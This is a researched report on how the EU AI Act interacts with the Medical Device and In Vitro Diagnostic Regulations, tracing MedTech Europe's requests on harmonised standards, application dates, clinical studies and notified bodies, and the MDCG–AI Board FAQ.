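# MedTech Europe and the implementation of the EU AI Act: standards, classification guidelines and the MDCG–AI Board FAQ

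## MedTech Europe and the two sets of rules for medical AI

MedTech Europe is the European trade association for companies that make medical devices, diagnostic tests and digital health products. According to MedTech Europe's *About us*, it began in October 2012 as an alliance of EDMA, which represented the diagnostics industry, and Eucomed, which represented device makers. Its members include more than 140 multinational corporations and more than 45 medical technology associations, and it says it represents some 38,000 businesses. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) gives almost the same figure for all medical technology companies in Europe, about 90% of which are small or medium-sized. MedTech Europe's figure therefore evidently includes the firms that belong to its member associations.

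A company that sells a medical product containing artificial intelligence in the European Union is subject to two sets of rules. The first is the EU's two device laws of 2017: the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), number 2017/745, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), number 2017/746, which covers tests on samples such as blood. The second is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2024, MedTech Europe has tried to influence the standards, guidelines and official answers that set out how manufacturers can comply with both.

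### How the MDR and IVDR work

Under the MDR, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating, monitoring or predicting a disease. Medical devices range from sticking plasters to pacemakers and body scanners, and include software. The IVDR also uses the manufacturer's intended purpose to define the products it covers, such as HIV tests and blood grouping tests.

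Both laws sort products into four classes by risk. Medical devices fall into class I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) or III (high). Diagnostic tests fall into classes A to D, based on the risk to public health as well as to the patient, because a wrong result for an infectious disease can harm people other than the one tested.

The class determines who checks the product before sale. The manufacturer of an ordinary class I device draws up the technical documentation and declares that the device meets the law, without outside assessment. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The European Commission's *Medical device classification* lists three kinds of class I device that also need a notified body, but for one aspect only: sterile devices, devices with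 a measuring function and reusable surgical instruments. According to the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Classification of medical devices*, a notified body assesses all diagnostic tests in classes B, C and D, but in class A it assesses only the sterilisation of products sold sterile. Once this procedure, called conformity assessment, is complete, the manufacturer may affix the CE mark and sell the product in the EU.

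Software is rarely in class I under Rule 11 of the MDR, although most stand-alone software was under the earlier directives. *Software as Medical Device* (2019), a note by the law firm Sidley on that year's official guidance, explained that class IIa had become the default for medical software and that some programs would go as high as class III. The reasoning is that nearly all such software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Rule 11 predates the AI Act but now strongly influences which medical AI the Act covers.

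A notified body also asks for clinical evidence, which is data showing that the device is safe, performs as claimed and benefits patients. Manufacturers collect this data in clinical investigations under the MDR or performance studies under the IVDR. A device under study does not yet carry a CE mark for the use being studied, and device law does not treat it as being on the market.

Under the MDR, manufacturers must keep gathering data on a device after it is sold, throughout its lifetime, and use the data to update its risk management and clinical evaluation. Makers of class IIb and III devices must update a periodic safety report at least once a year, and makers of class IIa devices at least every two years. Manufacturers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2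 days for a serious threat to public health.

The MDR took effect in May 2021 and the IVDR in May 2022. Few notified bodies had been designated at the start, and certification was delayed. By December 2025, the European Commission counted 51 for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR. Legislators have repeatedly given older products more time to move to the new rules. Those extensions end between 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2029, depending on the law and the risk class, so manufacturers and notified bodies will still be working on the transition when the AI Act's requirements start to apply.

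### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places its most detailed requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. For a medical device, the provider of the system is normally the manufacturer. The provider must manage the system's risks and use training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also write technical documentation and instructions, run a quality management system, and monitor the product after sale.

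Much of this will be familiar to a device manufacturer, which already has a risk management process, a technical file and a quality system, but the AI Act targets different risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists these as bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. It describes the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. Three provisions are meant to put this into practice by letting a manufacturer build the AI-specific work into its existing processes: Article 8(2) on the interplay with product law in general, Article 9(10) on risk management and Article 17(3) on quality management.

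Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a device manufacturer follows the conformity assessment that device law prescribes. The AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment, so there is no separate AI procedure. A notified body designated under the MDR or IVDR may check compliance with these requirements if that designation included an assessment of certain AI Act criteria for notified bodies. It must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

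Whether a product is high-risk at all depends, for devices, on Article 6(1). The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* presents it as a test with two conditions, both of which an AI system must meet:

- The AI system is itself a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires a third-party conformity assessment before the product goes on the market.

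The MDR and IVDR are both listed in Section A of Annex I, which covers products that must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. A program that looks for tumours in chest scans, for example, meets the first condition because it is itself a medical device. It meets the second because Rule 11 puts it in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. The program is therefore a high-risk AI system, without further inquiry into how dangerous it is. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices and diagnostics qualify in this way, and that only products that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain class I devices, can fall outside the high-risk category.

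The MDR and the AI Act use the word "risk" differently. A class IIa device is low to medium risk under the MDR, but if it runs on AI, it is "high-risk" under the AI Act.

AI built into a larger device is harder to classify, because the result depends on whether it is a safety component. The Digital Omnibus narrowed that term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or similar ends unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. In a ventilator, for example, an AI alarm that warns of a falling oxygen level would be a safety component, but a feature that only tidies the display probably would not.

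### When the requirements apply

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the date is now 2 August 2028.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional agreement in early May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026. MedTech Europe had campaigned for the delay, which legislators justified by citing late standards and member states that had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems.

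The high-risk rules for AI in products were delayed by one year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Some accounts of the change are misleading, including a post of 4 June in which MedTech Europe (2026) gave the original date as 2 August 2026, which would make the delay two years. That date applied to the high-risk systems in Annex III of the AI Act, which lists sensitive uses rather than products. The rules for those systems now start on 2 December 2027.

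Several other deadlines in the amended Act also bear on device makers.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product law together |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts limiting AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a template for monitoring plans after sale |
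| 28 January 2028 | Last day for device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin to apply to AI in products |
| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the system is an older one |

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before August 2028, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. Manufacturers update software often, so how long the exemption lasts for software depends largely on which changes count as significant.

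### Standards, guidelines and guidance

The AI Act requires, for example, that a manufacturer's data meet quality criteria and that its system be robust, but these requirements are too broad to design and test against. Three kinds of document are supposed to supply the detail, and they differ considerably in legal force.

Harmonised standards carry the most weight. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations, and JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes those for the AI Act. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and notified bodies must assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow them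 must show for itself that its product meets the requirements. A finished standard that the Commission has not yet cited may be useful to engineers, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law. Article 96 of the AI Act requires it to issue them on several subjects and to involve the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), for example, cover the Article 6(1) test. Guidelines do not bind the courts, and following them creates no presumption of conformity, but member states must take them into account when they set penalties and other enforcement measures under the Act.

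Guidance from the MDCG and the AI Board has the weakest formal status. The MDCG, or Medical Device Coordination Group, consists of representatives of the member states' device authorities and is chaired by the Commission. It publishes guidance on the MDR and IVDR. Its documents, such as *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), carry a disclaimer that they are not legally binding and do not represent the Commission's official position. The joint FAQ that the MDCG and the AI Board issued in June 2025, MDCG 2025-6, is guidance of this kind. In practice manufacturers can hardly ignore it, because the authorities behind it enforce device law.

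In an undated declaration of its memberships, MedTech Europe said it was invited as a stakeholder to around ten MDCG working groups and was also a stakeholder in the group that coordinates notified bodies.

### The requests of March 2024

The association set out its position on 13 March 2024, in response to the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) welcomed parts of the text, including its rules on data and human oversight, and made four main requests:

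- The Commission should produce guidelines quickly, well before the end of the transition period, with input from stakeholders including the MDCG.
- The general standards for the AI Act should align with the standards that already exist for particular sectors, including medical technology.
- Devices should go through a single conformity assessment, led by the procedures of the MDR and IVDR.
- Manufacturers should have a clear path for clinical and performance studies, so that a device would not need a CE mark under the AI Act before the study meant to test it.

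## Harmonised standards from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards, mainly determines how well they fit the standards device makers already use. It has finished its quality management standard, which the Commission cited in the Official Journal in October 2026. The draft risk management standard, which matters most to MedTech Europe's argument, went out for comment in May 2026.

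### What the Commission asked for

The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. According to slides circulated by the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC were to deliver them by April 2025. The Commission later revised the request to match the final Act, whose Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems.

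National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft at the enquiry stage, and normally vote again before publication. The Commission's AI Office attends the working groups and comments during their work. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews its substance before citing it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the second vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

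The table shows the drafts that matter most to device makers. The entries marked "in development" come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, a July 2026 overview by Luxembourg's standards authorities.

| Standard | Subject | Related article of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
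| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent to enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
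| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

At least one of these standards will miss the 2026 target. The catalogue entry for the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), lists a publication date of 30 May 2027.

EN 18286, which applies to every sector, progressed faster and became the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October.

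The process has also drawn criticism for being closed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the AI standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Some outside groups do take part, including the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

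### What MedTech Europe asked for

MedTech Europe has made three requests about the standards, and their wording has shifted over time.

MedTech Europe first asked JTC 21 to work with the device sector, encouraging CEN and CENELEC in March 2024 to consult their own device groups and industry. Article 40 of the AI Act supports this request, because it requires the Commission to specify that the standards must be consistent with those for products covered by existing EU safety law. In practice, this means coordination between JTC 21 and CEN-CLC/JTC 3, the committee responsible for the main device standards on risk and quality.

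The second request goes further, asking that compliance with device standards count as compliance with the AI Act. In 2024, MedTech Europe wanted quality management certificates issued under the MDR and IVDR to serve for the AI Act as well. In August 2025, its *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation* (2025) urged the Commission to confirm explicitly that following sector risk standards can fulfil AI Act obligations. In March 2026, its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) asked more modestly that sector frameworks satisfy the "corresponding" obligations "where appropriate".

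In both 2024 and 2025, the association also asked for international standards in preference to EU-only ones. The AI Act recommendations in its March 2026 paper do not include this request.

MedTech Europe addresses most of these requests to the Commission. The AI chapters of the three papers do not mention a formal role for the association in JTC 21 or any comments it has made on a draft standard, and no evidence of either has been found elsewhere.

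CEN and CENELEC have an advisory group on healthcare standards that could help with coordination. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Business sectors*, the group planned to examine existing standards for AI in healthcare during 2026, recommend the relevant ones, identify gaps that need filling to meet EU law, and then report to the technical boards. This is close to what MedTech Europe wants, although the group only advises and JTC 21 still writes the standards.

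### Risk management: ISO 14971 and Article 9

Device makers manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that the Commission has cited under both the MDR and the IVDR. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the AI Act defines it in almost the same words.

ISO 14971 and the AI Act differ in what counts as harm. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The AI Act does not define harm, but Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data.

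| | ISO 14971 | Article 9 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Health, property, environment | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Analysis of effects on rights |
| Use considered | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Little |
| Order of measures | Safer design, then protective measures, then information and training | Much the same | Little |
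| Remaining risk | Must meet the manufacturer's criteria, or medical benefits must outweigh it | Must be acceptable; benefits not mentioned | Criteria for risks to rights |
| Testing | Checks that the safety measures work | Uses metrics and thresholds set in advance | AI performance thresholds, if not already set |
| Vulnerable groups | Considered as part of the patient population | Separate attention to under-18s and other vulnerable groups | Documented assessment |
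| After sale | Review of production and field data | Review of monitoring data | Data on effects on rights |

The manufacturer of the program that looks for tumours in chest scans will already have identified a missed tumour as a hazard, and estimated how often a miss leads to late treatment and how badly patients would suffer. It may have responded by making the program more sensitive, or by telling radiologists to read every scan themselves. It can put all of this straight into its risk file for the AI Act.

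If the program misses more tumours in women than in men, more women will be treated late. This harms their health, so ISO 14971 covers it too, provided that the manufacturer tests women and men separately. A good risk file should therefore already deal with much of what the AI Act calls bias.

The program might also decide which scans a radiologist reads first, and make patients from one ethnic group wait a day longer on average. If the delay never affects anyone's treatment, an analysis under ISO 14971 would give it little or no weight, because nobody is injured. Under Article 9, it may still be a risk of discrimination that the manufacturer has to assess and reduce. Privacy raises a similar problem. ISO 14971 can deal with a data breach that causes a device to malfunction, but a leak of patients' scans that injures nobody falls outside its definition of harm.

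Article 9 limits the extra work to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a hospital's own decision to use the program unfairly may fall outside it. The manufacturer still needs a way to judge how serious an effect on someone's rights is, but the severity scales in a typical device file only range from minor injury to death.

Under Article 9(10) the manufacturer can keep a single risk management system, but the citation of ISO 14971 gives a presumption of conformity with device law only. For the same presumption under Article 9, a manufacturer needs a standard that the Commission has cited for the AI Act. The candidate is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that JTC 21 sent to enquiry in May 2026. In an article on the JTC 21 standards and medical devices, Alpo Värri of Tampere University notes that the presumption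 depends on implementing a standard in full. A manufacturer that kept to ISO 14971 and left out the draft's parts on rights would therefore have to show compliance with the requirements on rights in some other way.

MedTech Europe's second request can thus succeed for health and safety, but not for Article 9 as a whole. JTC 21 could write the final standard so that an ISO 14971 file satisfies the parts on health and safety, and the manufacturer would add the rest. The Digital Omnibus offers another way, as it now allows the Commission to limit an AI Act requirement to the extent that product law gives equivalent protection. The result would be much the same, because device law protects health and safety far more fully than other rights. The March 2026 wording, with its "corresponding" obligations, fits this outcome better than the broader request of August 2025.

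### Quality management: ISO 13485 and EN 18286

ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, covers areas including design control, suppliers, complaints, corrective action and record keeping. The Commission has cited it under both device laws. Article 17 of the AI Act requires written procedures for many of the same activities.

Article 17 also requires procedures for risk management under Article 9 and for managing data, from collection and labelling to storage and retention. ISO 13485 was not written for training data, and a certificate issued under it does not show whether a manufacturer has addressed risks to rights. MedTech Europe proposed in 2024 that device certificates count as meeting the AI Act's quality requirements, but they would be adequate evidence only if the certification audit also covered these two areas.

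The AI Act already divides one of these tasks the way the association would like. Providers of high-risk AI must report serious incidents, but under Article 73(10) device makers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights through the AI Act, while injuries and deaths are reported under device law. The same approach would work for much of quality management, with ISO 13485 as the base and EN 18286 adding what that standard lacks.

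### International or European standards

MedTech Europe's case for international standards is mainly about cost. A company that sells the same scanner in several countries does not want to prepare a separate risk assessment, documentation and tests for the EU. ISO 13485 illustrates the benefit of a shared standard, because the US Food and Drug Administration has based its own quality rules on it since February 2026. In its 2025 paper, MedTech Europe names ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 as the international frameworks it has in mind. Both are device standards, so this request partly repeats the previous one.

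ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, was published in 2023, but JTC 21 did not adopt it for Article 17 and wrote EN 18286 instead. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft "home-grown" and explains that quality in this standard means compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own policies and objectives, so a company could meet it and still fall short of a specific duty in Article 17.

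This is the main argument for EU-specific standards. JTC 21's scope requires it to consider international standards, but also to support EU legislation, principles and values. Article 40(3) of the AI Act requires standards writers to take account of international standards that are consistent with the Union's values and fundamental rights. A standard that did not cover fundamental rights could hardly give a presumption of conformity with a requirement to manage risks to them.

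Even so, JTC 21 does not have to write every standard from scratch. The European edition of ISO 14971 keeps the international text and adds annexes that show how it relates to the MDR and IVDR. The same method could work for technical subjects such as logging, where the EU's needs differ less from those of other countries. JTC 21 worked on adopting an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, but by July 2026 the Luxembourg overview listed it only among the international drafts, with a separate European draft on logging.

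In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's general rules on standardisation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the changes would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions and cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Even if adopted, they may come too late for most of JTC 21's current drafts.

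### The campaign for a later date

The late standards were one of MedTech Europe's best arguments for delaying the AI Act. On 1 August 2025, its *One year of AI Act* (2025) called for postponing the rules for AI in devices, then due in August 2027, to 2 August 2029. In a position paper later that month, MedTech Europe argued that standards expected only in 2026 would leave too little time to implement them. It also cited missing guidance, the continuing move to the MDR and IVDR, and the shortage of notified bodies.

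The Commission's November 2025 proposal took up part of this argument. The rules for AI in products would apply 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 August 2028. MedTech Europe's *Europe's health innovation needs true digital simplification* (2025) welcomed the mechanism but still asked for August 2029.

By March 2026, MedTech Europe wanted a longer delay with no final date. It proposed that the rules apply two years after a formal declaration that harmonised standards, guidance and notified bodies were all ready. A delay in any one of the three would have postponed the law for everyone. The proposal was also hard to reconcile with the paper's own call for a predictable framework, since no company could have known when the two years would begin.

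In the agreement of May 2026, legislators dropped the link between the application date and the readiness of standards. They fixed the date at 2 August 2028, the latest in the Commission's proposal. MedTech Europe got one of the two extra years it had first sought, but no guarantee that the standards would be ready by then.

Experience with device law gives manufacturers reason to worry about this. In December 2024, more than three years after the MDR took effect, the European Commission's *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024) still listed some of the standards requested for the MDR and IVDR as planned or in the final stages of adoption. The Commission has since continued to update its lists of cited standards. In January 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) amended the MDR list for subjects such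 as implants, sterilisation and clinical investigations. A parallel decision, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/197* (2026), covered sterilisation and labelling under the IVDR.

Yet the MDR has applied since 2021 despite these gaps, because harmonised standards are voluntary. MedTech Europe itself, in a 2025 paper, attributes the repeated extensions of the device deadlines largely to the slow designation of notified bodies, not to missing standards. This record suggests that compliance without cited standards is slow and uncertain rather than impossible.

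Companies also need time to apply a new standard. When the Commission updated the MDR list, it let manufacturers keep using the previous standard for label symbols until June 2031, according to the certification body DQS's *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR*. The AI standards will allow much less time. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard appears on schedule in May 2027 and takes as long, it will be cited around the end of August. Manufacturers would then have about eleven months before the August 2028 deadline, less than half the time MedTech Europe asked for.

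## The joint FAQ of the MDCG and the AI Board

The joint FAQ gave MedTech Europe the answer it wanted on technical documentation. Its answer on clinical studies was helpful but legally uncertain, and it left the main question about software updates to the Commission.

### How the FAQ came about

The FAQ appeared on 19 June 2025 with 36 questions and answers, according to the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). A draft from May, *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR)*, has 47 questions, many of them overlapping, and still shows its tracked changes and margin comments. Officials at the Commission's health department marked several passages for agreement at a meeting on 22 May. The comments mention input from two trade associations, AESGP for self-care products and FIDE for the dental industry. They do not name MedTech Europe, though the association later referred to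 discussions within the MDCG on one of the disputed points.

The final version omits two passages from the draft that were close to MedTech Europe's position. The first would have given device law precedence over the AI Act in clinical studies. The second would have had manufacturers judge changes to an AI device under the existing device framework. An official from DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for the AI Act, commented that the second passage was not correct and proposed deleting it.

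The final text opens with the usual MDCG disclaimer that the document is not legally binding and is not the Commission's official position. The MDCG and the AI Board also left the Commission free to adopt different guidance under the AI Act, and described the FAQ as a first set of answers that they would keep updating.

MedTech Europe does not seem to have issued a separate statement when the FAQ was published. Its press release of 1 August 2025 on the AI Act's first anniversary does not mention the FAQ. The association's first known comments on it are in its position paper of 20 August.

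### Device class and high-risk status

Suppose a manufacturer develops software that flags suspected lung nodules on CT scans for a radiologist to check. Lung nodules are small growths, some of which are cancerous. Under Rule 11 of the MDR, the software's class depends on how badly a wrong decision based on its output could harm a patient. A missed nodule can delay cancer treatment, so the manufacturer puts the software in class IIb.

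In question 2, the MDCG and the AI Board repeat the two conditions of Article 6(1) and add a table that applies them to each device class. AI software in class IIa, IIb or III is high-risk, so the nodule software would still be high-risk even if the notified body insisted on class III. The table is less reliable for AI built into a larger device, because it does not distinguish safety components from other parts.

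If a hospital builds the same software for its own patients, the software is not high-risk under Article 6(1), because no notified body assesses it. Article 5(5) of the MDR allows such in-house devices under certain conditions, for example that no equivalent product is on sale. The two bodies acknowledged that these devices may carry the same dangers for patients and promised further guidance on them.

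MedTech Europe did not contest the general result. In March 2024, it already expected many AI products in its sector to be high-risk, and it concentrated on how they would comply.

### One technical file

In the same paper, the association asked for Commission guidelines to state explicitly that one set of technical documentation can serve both laws. The answer to question 12 confirms this, citing Article 11(2) of the AI Act, which requires a single set for products such as medical devices. Because the Act already requires this, the FAQ's weak legal status matters little here. MedTech Europe did not repeat the request in the AI recommendations of its August 2025 and March 2026 papers.

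A single documentation file can still be long. The manufacturer of the nodule software already has to describe the software's architecture, data processing and risk management under the MDR. For the AI Act it must add, among other things, its main design choices, the computing resources it used for training and testing, its data governance and its performance results. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide for manufacturers, therefore advises them to extend their existing systems and warns that combining the two sets of requirements does not make them equivalent.

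The data section will probably take the most new work. According to question 11, the data should represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, and help identify groups for which the software may perform less well. If the manufacturer trained the software mainly on scans of older smokers, it would need to show how well the software finds nodules in younger people who have never smoked. The two bodies postponed more specific advice on data for medical devices until the Commission adopted its general guidelines.

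### Clinical investigations

The manufacturer needs clinical evidence before it can sell the nodule software. It might first run the software on stored scans with known outcomes, then ask radiologists at several hospitals to use it with current patients. In March 2024, MedTech Europe feared that the AI Act might require the software to have a CE mark before the hospital study.

This concern arises because the MDR expressly excludes devices under study from its definitions of "placing on the market" and "putting into service", while the AI Act has no such exception. The Act defines putting into service as supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use. Supplying the nodule software to a hospital for a study could fit that description.

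In question 25, the MDCG and the AI Board treat a clinical investigation or performance study of a high-risk device as real-world testing under the AI Act. Because Article 60(1) does not affect EU or national law on such testing of devices, they conclude that the study may go ahead if it complies with the applicable law, including the MDR or IVDR. They add that, under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are not yet on the market or in service.

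These two arguments conflict. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption is still in the Act. But the FAQ omits a sentence in the 2024 text that excludes real-world testing from the exemption. By calling the hospital study real-world testing, the two bodies take it outside the exemption they cite. The earlier test on stored scans is less of a problem because it does not take place in real-world conditions.

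Article 60 did not solve this in 2025. Under the AI Act's definition, real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by authorities, and Article 60 covers testing elsewhere. But at the time, Article 60 provided only for the high-risk systems in Annex III. The nodule software is high-risk through Annex I, so its manufacturer could not be sure that this exclusion applied.

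The FAQ's drafters had evidently struggled with the same problem. One passage of the May draft described the rules on clinical studies as *lex specialis*, a specific law that prevails over a general one, and provided for a single process. Under another passage, all the conditions of Article 60(4) applied as well. The final version includes neither passage. The *lex specialis* passage would have come close to the priority clause for device law that MedTech Europe's digital health director had called for in a blog post, *The landmark AI Act, its ripple effects on the medical technology industry* (Olbrechts, 2024).

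The legal doubt was real, but the practical risk was smaller because an authority that followed the FAQ would let the study proceed under device law. The law firm Plesner, in a note on Mondaq, also concluded that the MDR and IVDR alone govern clinical investigations. The high-risk requirements do not apply until August 2028, so a study that ends before then cannot breach them.

MedTech Europe's own papers sometimes weaken its case. In August 2025, it said that devices under study do not interact with patients, which would be wrong for the hospital study of the nodule software. In 2024, it had said that these devices are tested in real-world conditions, and Article 2(8) does not exempt such testing.

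MedTech Europe's main objection in August 2025 was that the FAQ was neither legally binding nor the Commission's official position. It asked for an explicit exemption for devices under study, provided that manufacturers followed device law and respected patient safety and data protection. In March 2026, it acknowledged that MDCG guidance had helped in practice, but said that interpretations still differed and an explicit exemption was still needed.

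The Digital Omnibus extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates this change to 2 August 2026. The manufacturer of the nodule software can now use Article 60 to test it in real-world conditions. A study that meets the article's conditions does not count as putting the software into service.

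This is a testing route with its own conditions, so it falls short of the exemption MedTech Europe requested. In the 2024 version of Article 60, those conditions include a testing plan approved by the market surveillance authority and a limit of six months, which can be extended once by up to six more. If they apply on top of device law, a two-year study that uses the software on patients' follow-up scans would not qualify. In March 2026, the association had warned against applying both sets of rules.

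### Assessment by a notified body

After the study, the manufacturer applies to a notified body. The MDCG and the AI Board confirm in their answers to questions 27 and 28 that the nodule software goes through a single assessment under device law. MedTech Europe had requested this, and Article 43(3) of the AI Act already provided for it.

The two bodies also settled which procedure applies when a device falls under both Annex I and Annex III. Emergency triage software, for example, is listed in Annex III, but if it is also a high-risk medical device under Article 6(1), it follows only the device procedure.

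Question 13 limits the extra work for notified bodies. They may continue to check only a sample of technical files for devices in classes IIa and IIb and for diagnostic tests in classes B and C. For class IIb, they must assess at least one representative device from each generic device group, a set of devices with similar purposes or technology. If a manufacturer sells software for liver scans and another similar product, the notified body may need to examine only one of the two files before issuing a certificate.

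The AI part of the assessment may still be demanding. In its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, expects its members to need access to manufacturers' training and test data in many cases. They may also have to run their own tests, which require good-quality independent data. Team-NB warns that secure access to patient data under data protection law could be too demanding for both notified bodies and manufacturers.

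These powers were disputed during the Omnibus negotiations. BSI (2026), whose group includes a notified body, asked legislators to restore references in Article 43(3) that allow notified bodies to assess the datasets behind AI in products.

### The shortage of notified bodies

The FAQ has no question on how a notified body obtains designation, the authority to check compliance with the AI Act. MedTech Europe feared that too few notified bodies would have it in time. In August 2025, it cited reports that relatively few planned to seek designation. It also cited disagreement among regulators over whether notified bodies needed full designation or only specific technology codes.

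These codes, set out in Regulation 2017/2185, describe the types of device and technology that a notified body may assess. In March 2024, MedTech Europe proposed using the existing codes for AI devices and letting notified bodies keep the same identification number. It also wanted the authorities that oversee notified bodies under device law to oversee them under the AI Act too.

On 1 August 2025, MedTech Europe urged the Commission to introduce AI-specific codes, but in its position paper less than three weeks later, it returned to the existing codes.

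The case for using existing codes is strong. *Simplification* (2025), a paper by the German medical technology association BVMed, reports that almost all notified bodies under the MDR were already authorised for the codes related to medical software. If authorities extended the scope of those codes, nearly all of these bodies could in principle assess the nodule software, whereas requiring full designation under the AI Act would put each body through a new procedure.

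Team-NB took much the same view in April 2025. It preferred extending existing device designations under Article 43(3) of the AI Act over full designation under Article 30, which it considered slow and mainly suited to Annex III systems. It was concerned about suggestions that authorities might not allow such extensions, and considered a refusal contrary to Article 43(3).

Team-NB was more optimistic than MedTech Europe about expertise. Notified bodies had assessed AI in medical devices for years, and Team-NB expected them to build the necessary capacity smoothly. It saw the main obstacles as administrative and legal, especially member states that had not yet passed the national laws needed for designation. In March 2026, MedTech Europe also pointed to the limited supply of AI specialists, for whom notified bodies must compete with other sectors.

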